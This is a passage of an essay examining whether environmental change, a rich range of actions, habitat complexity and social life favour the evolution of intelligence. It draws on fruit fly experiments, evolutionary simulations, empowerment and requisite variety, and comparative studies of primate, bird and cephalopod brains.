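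This is some of the best direct evidence that the pattern of change shapes learning, because the experimenter set the pattern rather than inferring it from an animal's history. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, call the literature of direct tests small and complain that "change" means markedly different things in different models. The evidence also concerns small adjustments to an existing ability. The fruit flies could already learn when the experiments began, and 40 generations of selection changed how well they learned and what they learned about. In the second experiment, selection favoured learning about whichever cue had been reliable. That is a kind of specialisation, so the result gives reason to doubt that a changing world will produce general intelligence.

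Learning also has drawbacks for flies. According to *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, flies selected to tolerate poor food as larvae, or to age more slowly, became worse learners. Such trade-offs may be why flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could.

### Surviving change without learning

Bet-hedging is one alternative to learning, and it doesn't require a brain. It means leaving fewer offspring in good times to avoid disaster in bad ones. Suppose a plant suited to wet years leaves 3 surviving offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, and a plant suited to dry years does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally common and unpredictable. A lineage that produces only wet-year plants multiplies by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 over one wet and one dry year, so it eventually dies out. A lineage that makes half its seeds of each kind multiplies by 1.6 every year. Biologists call this diversifying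 bet-hedging. In conservative bet-hedging, the lineage instead produces a single middling form that does tolerably in any year.

Another is genetic tracking, in which mutation and selection change the population as conditions change. Whether this works depends on how fast the organism breeds. A bacterium that divides every hour goes through more than 2,000 generations in a three-month winter, so its descendants can evolve to suit the cold. The same winter is only a small part of a deer's life, too short for deer to adapt this way. Breeding fast is therefore itself a response to change, but it is hard to combine with a large brain, which takes a long time to grow.

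A third possibility is to copy others, which saves an animal from having to learn for itself but works only if others have learned recently. *Model 18*, a tutorial on the evolution of social learning, rebuilds a model that Alan Rogers published in 1988. In it, copiers do well while they are rare. As they spread, more of them copy one another's outdated behaviour, until they do no better than animals that learn for themselves and the population as a whole has gained nothing. Later models include cleverer strategies that avoid this result. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* finds that copying has an advantage at intermediate rates of change. Simulations in *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* broadly agree: neither kind of learning evolves in a static world, individual learning evolves in a very variable one, and copying evolves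 alongside it at rates in between. In the model in *The forces at hand*, copying can make the burden of adjusting arbitrarily small, which lowers the rate of change at which adjusting is worthwhile, but adjusting is never worthwhile in a world that doesn't change.

Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, identified the conditions under which evolution switches between several of these responses. Their simulated animals had to match their insulation to a temperature that rose and fell in a cycle. The simulations varied the number of generations per cycle and the correlation between the temperature and a cue that the animals received beforehand. For each combination, 100 populations of 5,000 animals evolved for 50,000 generations, and almost all of them evolved the same response.

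| | Conditions change quickly, within a life or a few lives | Conditions change over many generations |
|---|---|---|
| Good cues | Keep adjusting throughout life | Adjust once, while growing up |
| Poor cues | Hedge | Let selection track the change |

Whether the animals could anticipate the temperature mattered more than whether it varied randomly or regularly. With one cycle per generation, even a weak cue, with a correlation of 0.3 with temperature, was enough to keep animals adjusting throughout life, although this result depends on Botero and colleagues having set a fairly small fitness penalty for adjustment.

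When they lowered that correlation to 0.2, populations crashed at once. The animals were poorly adapted to their new environment and usually died out before the necessary mutations arose. Slow breeders were more vulnerable to such transitions. This is a problem for the idea that upheaval favours intelligence, because large-brained animals tend to breed slowly.

Botero and colleagues suggest that cognition belongs in the top left of this table, and that it tends to improve where change is intense, short-term and only moderately predictable. That seems plausible, but their simulated animals had no cognition. Each one computed its insulation from the cue with a linear formula, and none learned.

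### Seasons and the price of a larger network

A bigger brain may not be a net benefit, even where adjusting to change is useful. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, compared two hypotheses that biologists usually test on brain sizes in seasonal habitats. The cognitive buffer hypothesis is that large brains evolved to help animals through changing conditions. The expensive brain hypothesis is that a lineage can enlarge its brain only by taking in more energy or using less elsewhere, so hard seasons may keep brains small.

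Their world closely resembles the meadow. An agent walks on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with ten edible items and ten poisonous ones. It sees the colours of the 9 by 9 squares around it, and can move in four directions or eat. An episode lasts 100 steps and contains between one and four seasons of equal length, each with its own colours for edible and poisonous food. The agent gets no separate signal that the season has changed.

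Populations of 150 neural networks evolved for 400 generations, with 20 runs for each number of seasons. Each network trained by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes and was then scored on its average over another 100. The 15 with the highest scores passed on their wiring and starting weights, but not what they had learned. An edible item was worth 1 point. In one version, every network lost 0.01 points per step. In the other, the loss grew in proportion to the network's size, so a network twice the starting size lost 2 points per episode instead of 1.

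Without the penalty for size, the number of seasons made no significant difference to the networks' size or complexity. With the penalty, networks tended to be smaller and less complex in worlds with more seasons. Heesom-Green and colleagues scored structural complexity by how evenly a network balanced separate clusters of nodes against short routes across the whole. The number of seasons had a correlation of about −0.41 with complexity and −0.43 with size on Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Most of this effect came from the four-season world, which differed clearly from the worlds with one and two seasons. The three-season world did not differ significantly from any of the others.

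The two correlations are probably one finding, because structural complexity seems to have depended mostly on network size. When Heesom-Green and colleagues replaced the fitness scores with random numbers, networks of a given size had much the same structural complexity as before. The larger networks that evolved without the charge were no better at finding food, which suggests that much of their extra wiring did little.

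Their explanation is that seasons made the task harder, so agents gathered less food and could support only smaller networks. Agents in four seasons did collect about 3.6 fewer items per episode (edible minus poisonous). But agents could not starve, and an extra connection lowered the score by the same amount however much food an agent had gathered, so a shortage of food did not prevent an agent from running a large network. Extra connections may instead have been less useful in the seasonal worlds, or harder to train.

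The experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that more change always selects for bigger or more intricate brains. It is much weaker evidence about learning, because the networks had no memory. Signals passed through them in one direction and left no trace for the next step, so an agent could not remember its last poisoning as the creature in the meadow did. Agents didn't need memory to handle the seasons either. The seasons came in the same order with the same colours in every generation of a run, and no colour was edible in one season and poisonous in another. A fixed list of eight colours would have worked all year, and on Stephens's account such a world should favour instinct. Heesom-Green and colleagues warn against generalising from environments this simple, and are now testing networks that have memory.

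### Living long enough to use it

Shulman and Bostrom point out that very deadly environments reduce the value of intelligence, because animals with short lives have less time to benefit from learning. They add that intelligence often comes with slower maturation, which makes this problem worse.

Suppose a learner in the meadow scores nothing for its first 20 steps and 0.5 points per step after that, while a creature with a mediocre instinct scores 0.2 points per step from birth. If both have a 1% chance of dying at each step, the learner can expect about 41 points and the instinctive creature 20. If the chance is 10%, the learner can expect about 0.6 points and the instinctive creature 2. The learner does better only when the risk is below about 4.5% per step. At that risk, the average life is about 22 steps, slightly longer than the 20 steps the learner goes without scoring.

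Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, found something similar without fixing the length of childhood. Their simulated foragers had brains of ten nodes and could evolve to spend more or less of their lives sampling food before they began to eat. Learning evolved less readily when foragers were short-lived or the environment hardly changed. But once learning had evolved, the foragers' learning strategy and later performance differed surprisingly little whether the good food changed every generation or every hundred generations.

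Change favours intelligence when it is frequent, structured and survivable. Inherited responses have to go out of date quickly, or a single life has to contain more situations than instinct can cover. What an animal learns has to stay true long enough to be useful, and the animal has to live long enough to use it. An engineer could set all three conditions by hand in a simulation, possibly with very little extra computation. For intelligence to go beyond simple associations, new situations probably have to look unfamiliar but work by the same principles as old ones. An animal that understood the principles would then do better than one that relearned every case. None of these models or experiments included that kind of change.

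## Does having more possible actions favour intelligence?

The last part of the objection's claim about selection is that intelligence evolves only in worlds where many actions are possible, because understanding an unfamiliar situation helps an animal only if it can also do something about it.

### What information is worth

If the creature in the two-berry meadow had to eat every berry it found, it would average zero points, even with perfect colour vision. Turner and colleagues point out that an environment's complexity depends partly on the animal, because it depends on how the results of the animal's actions differ from one state of the world to another. A forest that is varied for an animal with hands can be monotonous for one without them.

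The value of information is easy to calculate in a world with eight equally common conditions, each with one action that earns a point there and nothing elsewhere. A creature with k of the eight actions earns k/8 of a point per step if it can tell the conditions apart, and at most 1/8 if it can't. Information is therefore worth (k − 1)/8 of a point per step, which is nothing with one action, 1/8 with two and 7/8 with all eight.

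An extra action can make information less valuable. If the creature with all eight actions can also close a shell, and doing so earns 0.9 points in every condition, then knowing the condition adds only 0.1 points. Clams have evolved a similar defence. More actions favour cognition when each is best in different circumstances, but an action that works tolerably well everywhere reduces the benefit of cognition.

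### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what an agent with few responses can achieve. He introduced it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a game. The world picks a row of the table below, the agent sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

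An agent that needs outcome a can always get it by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it could play only α, each row would give a different outcome.

No column in this table contains the same letter twice. In any such table, each response (column) produces a given outcome for at most one disturbance (row), so an agent with c responses can secure that outcome against at most c disturbances. If there are r disturbances, at least r/c different outcomes will occur, however well the agent plays. With nine disturbances and three responses, the minimum is three. Measured in bits, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

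Ashby also showed that an agent's power to regulate can't exceed its capacity to pass on information about the disturbances. An animal that can distinguish only two kinds of food is no better off with twenty grips than with two. Better senses and a wider range of action each make the other more valuable, which is probably the best argument that selection would improve both together.

The law is weaker than it looks, though, because one response often deals with many disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web) gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment. The law also doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the right response. A camera with twenty settings, one of Ashby's examples, can handle twenty kinds of photograph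 without being intelligent.

### Counting what actions do

A list of actions can be long without giving an agent much influence. Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, counts effects instead. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later sensor reading, and I is mutual information, the number of bits the reading reveals about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. If each action always has the same effect, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. Sixteen buttons that produce only four distinguishable results give 2 bits, not 4. Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. If a creature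 can step left or right but the wind reverses its step 11% of the time, its empowerment is about half a bit instead of one.

The difference can be very large over several steps. A creature on an open grid that moves north, south, east or west ten times has 4^10, or about a million, possible sequences of moves, but they end on only 121 different squares. Its empowerment over position is therefore about 7 bits, although specifying a sequence takes 20 bits. In a narrow corridor, where walls block two of the four directions, it can reach 21 squares, which gives about 4.4 bits. The corridor reduces the creature's effective range of action, while its nominal range stays at four actions.

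*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) explains that an agent's influence counts towards its empowerment only if the agent can observe the result. The original measure of empowerment also assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on everything observed so far. That version suits questions about intelligence better, because an agent that can adjust its actions along the way has more control over where it ends up.

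Empowerment does not measure whether outcomes are useful. A creature that can switch twenty lights on and off has 20 bits of empowerment but may still starve. A partial remedy is to count only the parts of the world that matter to the agent. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows for this with a "sensor" that picks out what the agent seeks to control. If the sensor registered only stored food, the lights would add nothing to the meadow creature's empowerment.

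### More actions, more to search

The strongest argument against is that having more possible actions makes good behaviour harder to find. With four actions there are about 10^6 ten-step sequences, and with twenty there are about 10^13. A program that tried a million sequences a second would take about a second to try every four-action sequence and about four months to try every twenty-action one. If only one sequence earned any reward, a lineage or a learner searching blindly would be far better off with four actions.

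Reinforcement learning usually avoids searching whole sequences. When an agent can observe which of S states it is in, the best general upper bound on how much experience it needs grows roughly in proportion to S × A, where A is the number of actions. The bound also grows with the length of the task and the accuracy required. Going from four actions to twenty multiplies it by about five, rather than by ten million.

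Suppose a combination lock has ten steps and twenty options per step. If it clicks after each correct choice, a methodical learner needs at most about 200 attempts, because the learner can settle one step before going on to the next. If the lock stays silent until the end, the learner may have to try all 10^13 or so combinations. The clicks save attempts by letting the learner build on partial success, and evolution depends on partial success in much the same way.

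Adding redundant actions makes learning slower without making intelligence more useful. If the meadow creature had ten indistinguishable ways to eat and ten to leave, the bound would rise tenfold, but its empowerment and the value of knowing a berry's colour would stay the same. Selection would favour creatures that ignored the duplicates.

Structure can make a large set of actions manageable. Grouping actions that have similar effects might reduce twenty choices to four. Reusing routines also helps. A creature with eight five-step routines can fill ten steps in only 8 × 8 = 64 ways, though it will miss any solution that can't be built from those routines. If a body has eight limbs with four movements each, there are 4^8 = 65,536 joint actions, but when the effects of the limbs add up, the animal has only 8 × 4 = 32 effects to learn. Finding such structure is itself part of intelligence.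 A large action space could therefore favour intelligence indirectly, but only if it has structure to find, because animals that discover which actions belong together would then have an advantage.

### Hands and brains

Primates are useful for testing these ideas because species differ so much in what their hands can do. For *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016) recorded 962 bouts of food handling by 36 non-human primate species in zoos. They sorted the movements into eight levels of complexity, according to whether an animal used one hand or both, moved its fingers together or separately, and handled one object or two. Species that managed a high level could usually manage the lower ones too.

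Larger-brained species handled food in more complex ways. In the best-fitting model, which covered 34 species and accounted for body mass, species with twice the brain size scored about 0.9 levels higher on average. Ground-living species scored higher than tree-living ones by a similar amount. Manipulation scores also rose with performance in cognitive tests, which is useful evidence because brain size alone is a doubtful measure of intelligence. Tool-using species scored about 0.9 levels higher than others, but tool use explained only around an eighth of the variation. Heldstab and colleagues also scored people eating in a Zurich university cafeteria, who averaged 5.4. The trend in other primates predicts 4.98 for a brain of human size.

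Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, studied bones instead of behaviour, which let them include extinct species. Across 95 living and fossil primates, those with larger brains had longer thumbs relative to their fingers. The slope was 0.11 to 0.13 on logarithmic scales, so a doubling of brain size went with a thumb about 8 or 9% longer. The relationship was slightly weaker but still present when they left out humans and our extinct relatives. Human thumbs are unusually long for our fingers, but about as long as the primate trend predicts once brain size is included.

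The two studies differ on tools. Baker and colleagues found no difference in thumb length between primates that use tools and primates that don't. This result need not contradict the zoo observations, since an animal can use an ordinary thumb in an elaborate way. The aye-aye, a large-brained lemur whose long, thin fingers look badly suited to fine work, handles food in more complex ways than other lemurs.

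Neither study shows that better hands caused larger brains. Dexterous hands may have made extra brainpower more useful, or larger brains may have made dexterity possible. Heldstab and colleagues favour a feedback loop between the two. Life on the ground could also have encouraged both. The statistics correct for the resemblance between related species, but they don't establish which trait changed first. Experimenters can't set the range of action of a lineage of monkeys, but they can set it for simulated agents, some of which have learned to use tools.

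The function of the extra brain tissue is also unclear. Baker and colleagues state that their analysis does not treat brain size as a measure of general cognitive ability. Part of the correlation may reflect the neural tissue needed for fine control of the hand. In both studies the link was with the neocortex and not with the cerebellum, which helps control movement. This is some evidence against a purely motor explanation, but the neocortex also contains motor areas, and the samples for brain regions were small. Heldstab and colleagues cite an earlier study of carnivores that found no relationship between brain size and forelimb dexterity, and suggest that paws may leave too little room for improvement. If so, a larger brain helps with manipulation only in animals whose limbs already allow it.

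### The octopus's arms

The octopus is an extreme case of an animal with many possible actions. Each of its eight arms can bend, twist, stretch or shorten anywhere along its length, and has hundreds of suckers that move independently. *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* (Olson and Ragsdale, 2026) describes the arms as having nearly infinite degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways of moving. If the octopus had to control all of this movement centrally, it would need an enormous brain even for a simple action such as reaching for a crab.

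The octopus reaches in a much simpler way. In *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, Levy and Hochner (2017) explain that it pushes a bend along the arm towards the target, which reduces the movement to three or four controlled quantities. Two set the direction of the arm's base, one moves the bend, and another may control how far the arm lengthens. An amputated arm makes the same movement when an experimenter briefly stimulates its nerve cord, so the arm itself contains the program. To bring food to its mouth, the octopus forms a temporary elbow. One wave of muscle activity starts from the food and another from the base of the arm, and the arm bends where they meet, so the brain doesn't have to calculate the position of the joint.

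Much of an octopus's nervous system lies in its arms. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* puts about 330 million of its 500 million neurons outside the central nervous system. Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale (2024), in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, report that the arms' nerve cords have four times as many neurons as the central brain. Control is only partly local. The brain starts and adjusts the arms' programs, and Olson and Ragsdale found bundles of nerve fibres running lengthwise within each arm that could coordinate distant suckers and muscles.

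Most of this evidence comes from aquariums, but wild octopuses also seem to simplify how they control their arms. Katija, Huffard and colleagues (2025), in *In situ light-field imaging of octopus locomotion reveals simplified control*, filmed a deep-sea species crawling over rocks more than 3,000 metres down. Its arms bent mainly where they touched the ground and stretched mainly just above, rather like a leg with a foot. These octopuses used their arms in a loose cycle, but Levy and Hochner had found no rhythm in the crawling of a shallow-water species, so how the brain coordinates the arms remains unsettled.

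Simple control still allows varied behaviour. *Research Characterizes Remarkable Skills of Octopus Arms in the Wild* (Galoustian, 2025) reports on a study of nearly 4,000 arm movements by three wild octopus species. The researchers could describe the movements with four basic deformations. These made up 12 actions, which the animals combined in 15 kinds of behaviour, such as crawling and a "parachute attack" on prey. Grouping and reusing movements in this way makes a large search manageable. Octopuses' arms may well have helped to make them intelligent, but the number of possible movements seems to have led to simpler control and many more neurons in the arms. It is much harder to tell whether it also led to better reasoning.

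### Tools and words

Burying a berry, unlike eating it, creates a new situation that the creature can use later. The creature has only six actions, but if each of the meadow's 10,000 squares may or may not hold a buried berry, there are 2^10,000 possible arrangements. Most of these call for the same behaviour, so the number greatly exaggerates the meadow's complexity. Still, a few actions with lasting effects can produce far more new problems than a thousand actions whose effects vanish at once. Lasting effects can also work like the clicks of the lock, since a half-finished tool or shelter preserves progress and lets the creature see what remains to be done.

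Tools add to the action space. A monkey with a suitable stone can crack nuts that it couldn't open by hand, and a sharp stone can be used to make other tools. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that ground-living primates do better with tools partly because a tool dropped on the ground stays within reach, while one dropped from a tree tends to be lost. A monkey in a tree is therefore less likely to build on its earlier work, even if it has the same hands.

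Language combines a small set of actions in a similar way. Twenty words can form 3.2 million five-word sequences, and grammar lets a listener understand many of them on first hearing. The sounds fade immediately, but they can change what other people know and do for years. An animal that communicates this way benefits from working out what new combinations mean, which it couldn't do with a fixed list of responses.

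Termites suggest that the ability to make lasting changes to the environment isn't sufficient to favour general intelligence. Their mounds outlast the termites that built them, and each termite responds to what others have built, yet none seems to plan the mound. Lasting changes probably favour general intelligence only when animals can use the results in new ways that inherited routines don't cover. The objection is therefore most plausible if "many actions" means actions that agents can combine to alter their world and then build on the results. Giving simulated creatures a longer list of actions takes almost no extra computation, but if they can alter their world in open-ended ways, the simulation has to track their changes and compute the consequences.

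## What do animal brains show about habitat and social life?

If complex environments favour intelligence, animals in more complex habitats or societies should be more intelligent than their relatives elsewhere. Biologists have mostly tested this by comparing brain sizes, and their results conflict. One of the more informative studies of habitat used a simulated chase instead of real animals, so the experimenters could change the terrain and keep everything else the same.

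### Where planning helps

Vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago. Air is far clearer than water, so they could see about 100 times as far. A fish often has only about a second to react to a predator, while an animal on land has much longer. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) asked when using that time to plan would help.

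The simulated prey had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares to reach safety, at least 14 moves away. A predator, on average one and a half times as fast, chased the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. Some prey planned by working through up to 5,000 possible future states before each move, enough to look about six moves ahead. Other prey acted from habit, picking a route that had worked before and following it to the end, whatever the predator did.

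In the runs meant to resemble open water, the grid was empty and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often, and also gained more from simulating extra states. But habit did about as well as the fullest planning, because the successful routes were nearly all the same and kept to the edge of the grid. In the runs meant to resemble land, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way. Mugan and MacIver graded the clutter by its entropy, which corresponds to these shares of blocked squares:

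| Terrain | Squares blocked | Successful routes | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Up to about 5% | Much alike | No significant difference |
| Patchy | About 8–15% | Varied | Planners survived more often |
| Dense | About 19–32% | Much alike | No significant difference |

In patchy terrain, prey that planned hid behind obstacles and lured the predator out of position. When Mugan and MacIver limited these prey to seeing five squares or fewer, they did no better than far-sighted prey acting from habit. Planning was therefore most useful when the terrain was patchy and the prey could see far.

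Mugan and MacIver then compared their grids with measurements of real habitats. Savanna-like land, where patches of cover alternate with open ground, resembled the grids that favoured planning. Open water and flat seabeds were too bare to favour it, and coral reefs and large seagrass beds were too dense. Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move onto land was an important step in the evolution of planning.

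The result about terrain is more convincing than the inference about evolution. Prey acting from habit could not respond to the predator. A creature that kept the nearest obstacle between itself and the predator might have survived nearly as often as a planner, but the experiment included no such creature. The planners also had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, and spent no energy on thinking. So planning would be useful in such terrain, but it doesn't follow that selection would produce it. Many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that they plan, perhaps because their brains are too small or too slow. Octopuses and their relatives live in the sea but provide some of the best evidence of planning in any invertebrate.

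In the simulation, more clutter made planning more useful only up to a point, so a world built to rerun evolution can contain too much clutter as well as too little. The terrain took almost no computation because it was only a list of blocked squares, but planning took so much that Mugan and MacIver simulated it in only one of the two animals.

### Seasons and brain size

The cognitive buffer and expensive brain hypotheses, which Heesom-Green and colleagues tested on evolving networks, come from research on animals. A clever animal may survive food shortages by switching foods or feeding places, but its large brain also needs a lot of energy. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that a starving animal can't save energy by reducing the supply to its brain, and that interrupting this supply generally does lasting harm.

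In the largest test in birds, *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) measured the skull volume of 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species by filling the skulls with lead shot. They used 15 years of satellite records to measure how much plant growth and snow cover varied where each species lived. Among birds that stay in one region all year, those in more variable places had larger brains for their body size, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts.

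The effect was small, however. The statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation in brain size, mostly through body size, and environmental variation accounted for only 4% of that. Its share was much higher in some groups, at 44% in owls and 19% in woodpeckers and their relatives. The pattern disappeared in the order that includes pheasants and grouse. Some of these birds survive the winter on conifer needles, which are poor food but available all year, so they have less need to explore or learn. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* also uses grouse as an example of birds that live in variable places without large brains. Migration is another way to avoid the demands of a variable environment. Migratory birds had smaller brains than residents, and the further they travelled, the smaller their brains were.

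Frogs fit the expensive brain hypothesis better. In *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs*, Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2017) compared 30 species and found smaller brains where seasons were stronger. Sayol and colleagues report that tests of the cognitive buffer hypothesis in primates have generally been inconclusive.

These findings are compatible if hard seasons both make cleverness more useful and make it harder to feed a brain. Cleverness may help an owl find more food in winter, but it doesn't help a frog that lies dormant. Sayol and colleagues' reconstruction of the bird family tree suggests that brains grew after lineages moved into seasonal regions, but they could not rule out that birds with large brains were better at settling there.

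The 4% matters more to the objection to the evolution anchor than the direction of the effect does. If strong seasonal change were close to necessary for a large brain, it should explain far more than 4% of the differences in brain size among birds. But seasons are only one kind of change, and a bird in a steady climate may still face a varied environment.

### Group size or fruit?

According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in groups. The psychologist Robin Dunbar, its best-known defender, criticised Godfrey-Smith in a Times Higher Education review for neglecting it. A group of five animals contains 10 pairs, each with its own history of favours and quarrels, while a group of 50 contains 1,225. Rivals also get harder to outwit as they improve at deception, whereas a fruit tree gets no harder to find as monkeys improve at finding it. Social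 life could therefore keep producing the new kinds of decision that a lineage needs for its brain to continue improving.

In many studies, primates that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, but *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) found no such link in a much larger sample. It accounted for body size and ancestry and found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but that neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien's account of how the project began, describes two earlier studies that used different sets of species. One found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other found them in species where many males and females mate with one another, yet each presented its result as support for the social brain hypothesis.

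The fruit result has two possible explanations. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may require a better brain. It also provides more energy than leaves, so it may simply fuel a brain that evolved for another reason.

In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) argues that predators drove primates into larger groups, that larger groups selected for larger brains, and that a diet with more fruit supplied the energy. He compared pairs of related species and found a correlation of 0.61 between differences in group size and differences in relative brain size. He thinks studies that found no link tested what limits brain size instead of what selects for it.

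That distinction is reasonable, but the new evidence for it is thin. The dataset yields only 31 pairs of species. Dunbar divided them into five clusters according to the pattern in the data, and one cluster contains only the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. He also infers the causal order from correlations among living species, which can't show directly whether large groups favoured large brains or large brains made large groups possible.

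Such conflicts are common enough that *Whatever you want* is subtitled "Inconsistent results are the rule, not the exception, in the study of primate brain evolution".

### Octopuses and other hard cases

Octopuses are a useful test of whether a large brain requires a social life, because most are solitary, live short lives, and get little or no care from their parents. For *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026), Basava, Bendixen and colleagues read 3,933 papers to collect data on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. They had published their predictions in advance, using a mathematical model in which animals that learn alone evolve larger brains when learning gives them access to more food.

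Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those in open water. This link was about two-thirds as strong as the link between brain size and body size. Species found in shallower water also had larger brains. Species that gather in groups tended to have smaller brains, but this result was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The same tendency appeared among squid and cuttlefish alone, so it was not due only to solitary octopuses.

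This is good evidence that a large brain doesn't require a complicated society. It is weaker evidence that complex habitats favor large brains, because shallow seafloors offer more food as well as more variety. As with fruit, the habitat may require a better brain, or it may just provide enough food to support one. The result is also somewhat at odds with Mugan and MacIver's inference about land, since their model gives planning little advantage in reefs and seagrass beds.

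Other groups of animals don't follow a single pattern. Basava and colleagues list studies in which birds living in groups of about 5 to 30 had larger brains than solitary birds or birds in big flocks, and in which solitary mole-rats and reptiles had larger brains than social ones. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports the social brain hypothesis. It compares wild fish within species, which avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. Basava and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found a positive link between sociality and cognition overall, though most of the studies were of mammals and birds.

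One problem is the use of brain size to measure intelligence. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes the link between brain size and cognitive ability as still highly controversial. Relative brain size predicted which of 39 carnivore species could solve a problem. But Basava and colleagues cite a comparison of mammals and birds in which self-control rose with absolute brain size and was only weakly related to brain size relative to the body. Most of these studies use relative size, which is also sensitive to body weight. Dunbar says body weight can differ by up to 50% between populations of one species.

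Directly testing animals' abilities avoids this problem but has not settled the argument. Macaque species differ greatly in how tolerant their societies are, but *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* found little difference in how well they understand what others know or want.

### What might have enlarged human brains

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to go beyond correlations by modelling how a large brain could evolve. In their model, a female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. Her brain uses energy to gain and keep skills, which she uses to overcome challenges and obtain more energy. Selection acts on how she divides her energy at each age.

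An individual can face four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner took the energy needs of brains and bodies from published measurements, then searched for a mixture of challenges that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies. In the best mixture, about 60% of challenges were alone against nature, 30% with a partner against nature, 10% with a partner against another pair, and almost none alone against another individual.

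These figures are shares of the challenges that individuals faced, and don't measure how much each type of challenge contributed to our large brains. In the best-fitting version of the model, only the challenges against nature made brains larger. Cooperation made them smaller, because an animal could rely on its partner's skills. Competition between individuals could produce large brains under some assumptions, but on bodies smaller than ours. If competition was too frequent, the arms race that is supposed to drive social intelligence made rivals so hard to beat that growing a brain or body was no longer worthwhile. Selection then favoured breeding early, and individuals could end up with hardly any brain.

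Human-sized brains also evolved only if additional skill kept bringing in substantially more energy. Suppose a child's first year of learning adds one unit of benefit and each later year adds half as much as the year before. Three years then add 1.75 units, and ten years add only about 2. If each year instead adds 90% as much as the year before, three years add 2.7 units and ten years add 6.5, so a brain that can keep learning is much more valuable. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have slowed the decline in benefits, because a child who can learn from others' accumulated skills takes longer to run out of useful things to learn. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* recovers the same results with a newer version of the model, and attributes brain growth to more ecological challenges and this slower decline in the benefits of learning.

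The anthropologist Richard McElreath welcomed the approach in *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018), because a model this specific can fail in informative ways. But he pointed out that the model contains no cultural dynamics, so any role for culture remains speculative. He added that some predictions depend on details such as how skill turns into reproductive success, and he saw no clear implications for other species.

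*Why did the human brain size evolve?* explains that the percentages came from fitting the model to adult brain and body sizes, and that few data exist to test them. For Neanderthals, the fit gives 80% individual and 20% cooperative challenges, which implies that our species spent twice as much of its time on cooperative problem-solving. Matching two adult sizes is not very hard when three proportions can vary. The model also reproduced the timing of human growth and maturity fairly well, which is more impressive.

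If the model is roughly right, human-level brains did not require surroundings that kept getting harder. In the model, nature never changes in response to what the animals do. Instead, the stock of skills that people could learn from one another may have grown, and a simulation could store those skills in its agents and their behaviour without a more detailed landscape.

### What Earth's record can prove

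The comparative studies don't settle what causes intelligence, but Moravec's point that it evolved separately on different branches of the tree of life still holds. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar abilities convergent evolution. Shulman and Bostrom develop the point further. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

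Evidence from other animals is better than evidence from the human case, which is subject to an observation selection effect because anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve must live where it did. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10^1000 does. If we live in the second kind, a single rerun of Earth's evolution would almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence, however much computation it used.

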